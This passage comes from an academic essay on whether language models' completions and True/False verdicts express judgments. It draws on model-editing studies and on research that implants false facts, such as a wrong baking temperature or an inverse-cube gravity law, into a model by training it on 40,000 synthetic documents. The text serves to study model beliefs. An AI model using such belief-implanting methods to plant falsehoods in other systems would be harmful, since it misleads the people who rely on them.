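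However, a link in one direction, from Oasis to the Boardwalk, would be enough. When "Oasis" appears among the options, a model can recall that Oasis is linked to the Boardwalk and match this with the club named in the question. It can't do this with the open question, which doesn't mention Oasis. On this explanation, the model recognizes the answer by recalling a fact about it and comparing that fact with the question, which is how the ingredient view describes verification.

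A model can choose the best answer from four bands without accepting any of them as correct, just as it can when it ranks answers in the Volvo example.

### Changing what a model completes

If a completion expresses a judgment, changing the completion should also change the judgment. Researchers can test this with model editing. They alter a small part of a network so that it completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", then check what else has changed.

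The usual methods build on Meng and colleagues' causal tracing, which pointed to the MLPs at the subject's last token. Let $k_i$ be the vector that enters one of these layers at "Tower". A search then finds a vector $m_i$ that would make the network output "Rome" if it replaced the layer's normal output. The method changes the layer's weights $W$ by the amount $\Delta$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{i \in \text{edits}} \lVert (W+\Delta)k_i - m_i \rVert + \lambda \sum_{j \in \text{other facts}} \lVert (W+\Delta)k_j - m_j \rVert$$

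The first sum produces the new completions, and the second preserves other facts by keeping the layer's output for them unchanged. The formula has no term for truth or for claims that follow from the edit.

The construction also suggests why edits don't carry over to the reverse direction. The change takes effect when the network processes the subject, "Eiffel Tower", which doesn't appear in the question "Which famous tower is in Rome?" This fits Meng and colleagues' finding that the two directions of the Space Needle fact need separate edits.

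After an edit, the new answer may be tied to little more than the subject's name. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that some edited models often produce the new object whenever the subject appears. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested this with negation, using nine editing methods on a Llama and a Qwen model. One edit changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The edited models tended to write "English" after both "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not".

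They also tried the opposite edit, teaching the models to complete "is not" with "English". The Hoibalbali experiment lacked this kind of training, which makes the pairing familiar while denying the claim. After edits with a method called MEMIT on facts from CounterFact, Llama completed the affirmative sentence with the denied object in 81.5 percent of cases, so the edit had linked the two names largely regardless of the "not" between them.

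Liu and colleagues go too far when they write that every method collapses on every dataset. On one of their four datasets, Llama put the new object after "not" in only 4 to 8 percent of cases. The unedited LLaMA-2 made the same mistake with Paris and France, so the problem isn't limited to edited facts. Comparing edited facts with facts the models learned in ordinary training would show how much of the failure comes from editing.

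### Verdicts after an edit

Liu and colleagues also asked the edited models for a verdict on the new claim. The prompt allowed only "True" or "False", so the models could not reason in writing first. These are the results for MEMIT, in percent:

| Dataset | Llama, new completion | Llama, verdict "true" | Qwen, new completion | Qwen, verdict "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 64.6 | 93.4 | 37.3 |
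| ZsRE | 95.4 | 64.4 | 96.5 | 48.8 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 60.9 | 58.0 | 13.6 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 32.8 | 69.9 | 14.9 |

Edits often changed how a model completed a sentence without changing whether it labeled the claim true or false, especially in the Qwen model. A model could complete the sentence about Darrieux with "English" and still label as false the claim that English was her mother tongue. In such cases, it is hard to argue that the completion expressed a judgment.

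Yet the verdict did change quite often, even though the edit targeted only the completion. In Llama, it changed for more than 60 percent of the statements counted in three datasets. This is some evidence that verdicts draw on the same stored information as completions, and it is fairly close to the missing experiment on the two circuits.

Liu and colleagues left out statements that a model had called true both before and after the edit. This removes some answers that came from a tendency to say "true", but it also lowers the scores, because statements that went from "true" to "false" stayed in. They also made 2,000 edits to each model, which may have affected its verdicts generally. With one method, Qwen called 74.1 percent of the new MQuAKE claims true, although only 38.2 percent of its completions had changed. A drift towards answering "true" could explain this, and testing other false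 claims about the same people would reveal it.

Their test covered only the new claims, so the edited models may have accepted the old ones too. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) reports that after many successful edits, the original statement, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", still counted as true. This measure seems to concern the words of the original answer, so it is weaker evidence than an explicit verdict, but the result is consistent with what Davidson and colleagues found after retraining.

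### Using and defending a changed fact

An edit that amounted to a new judgment should also affect what the model does afterward. *MQuAKE* (2023), which introduced one of the datasets above, counts an edit as fully successful only if the answers to questions that depend on it also change. For example, if an edit changes who the model says is prime minister of the United Kingdom, its answer about the prime minister's spouse should change too. Davidson and colleagues report that, in earlier research, edits often failed to carry over to such questions.

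Slocum and colleagues looked at more distant consequences. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, including the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They then gave the model tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. These tasks resemble Herrmann and Levinstein's umbrella example.

They compared three ways of implanting a fact. Editing the weights directly worked badly on these tasks. A persuasive prompt often made the model use the false temperature, but the model tended to drop the claim when challenged. Training on 40,000 artificial documents written as if the fact were true worked best. The model then used the fact in its tasks and usually defended it through four rounds of debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. Only implanted facts that plainly conflict with basic knowledge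 remained fragile.

The prompted model's behavior is closer to what Chalmers calls supposition than to belief. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training that makes prompted facts more effective, but the model still gives up these facts more easily under push-back than facts implanted through documents.

After training on documents that said gravity follows an inverse cube law, a model used this law to solve physics problems. Yet when Slocum and colleagues asked it to find errors in a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false. This is the reverse of the Hoibalbali experiment, in which the updated models accepted a claim they no longer produced.

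### Coherence when claims compete

Verdicts do better than completions on the first two tests of judgment. They respond to the stated object, since the models accepted Hoibalbali for the invented disease but not for malaria, and they can be positive or negative. The implanted facts show that a changed claim can also guide decisions, as the fifth test requires, though this depends heavily on how researchers change the claim. The third test is mostly unresolved. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing on recall, but many of the edited completions failed under negation, and none of these studies systematically tested verdicts on negated claims.

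Coherence is the greatest difficulty. People also hold incompatible beliefs, especially when they learned them at different times and never compared them, so a model that accepts two conflicting closing prices in separate conversations could still be judging each one. But accepting any claim above some threshold of familiarity would easily explain the same behavior, which counts against this interpretation.

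A more informative test would present both claims together, using a relation that allows only one answer. Both explanations predict that the model will prefer the stronger answer. But if the verdicts come only from separate thresholds, the model should still accept the weaker answer when later asked about it alone, whereas if it judges the claims, choosing one should lead it to reject the other. The prompts would have to exclude written reasoning, since otherwise the model could copy its earlier choice.
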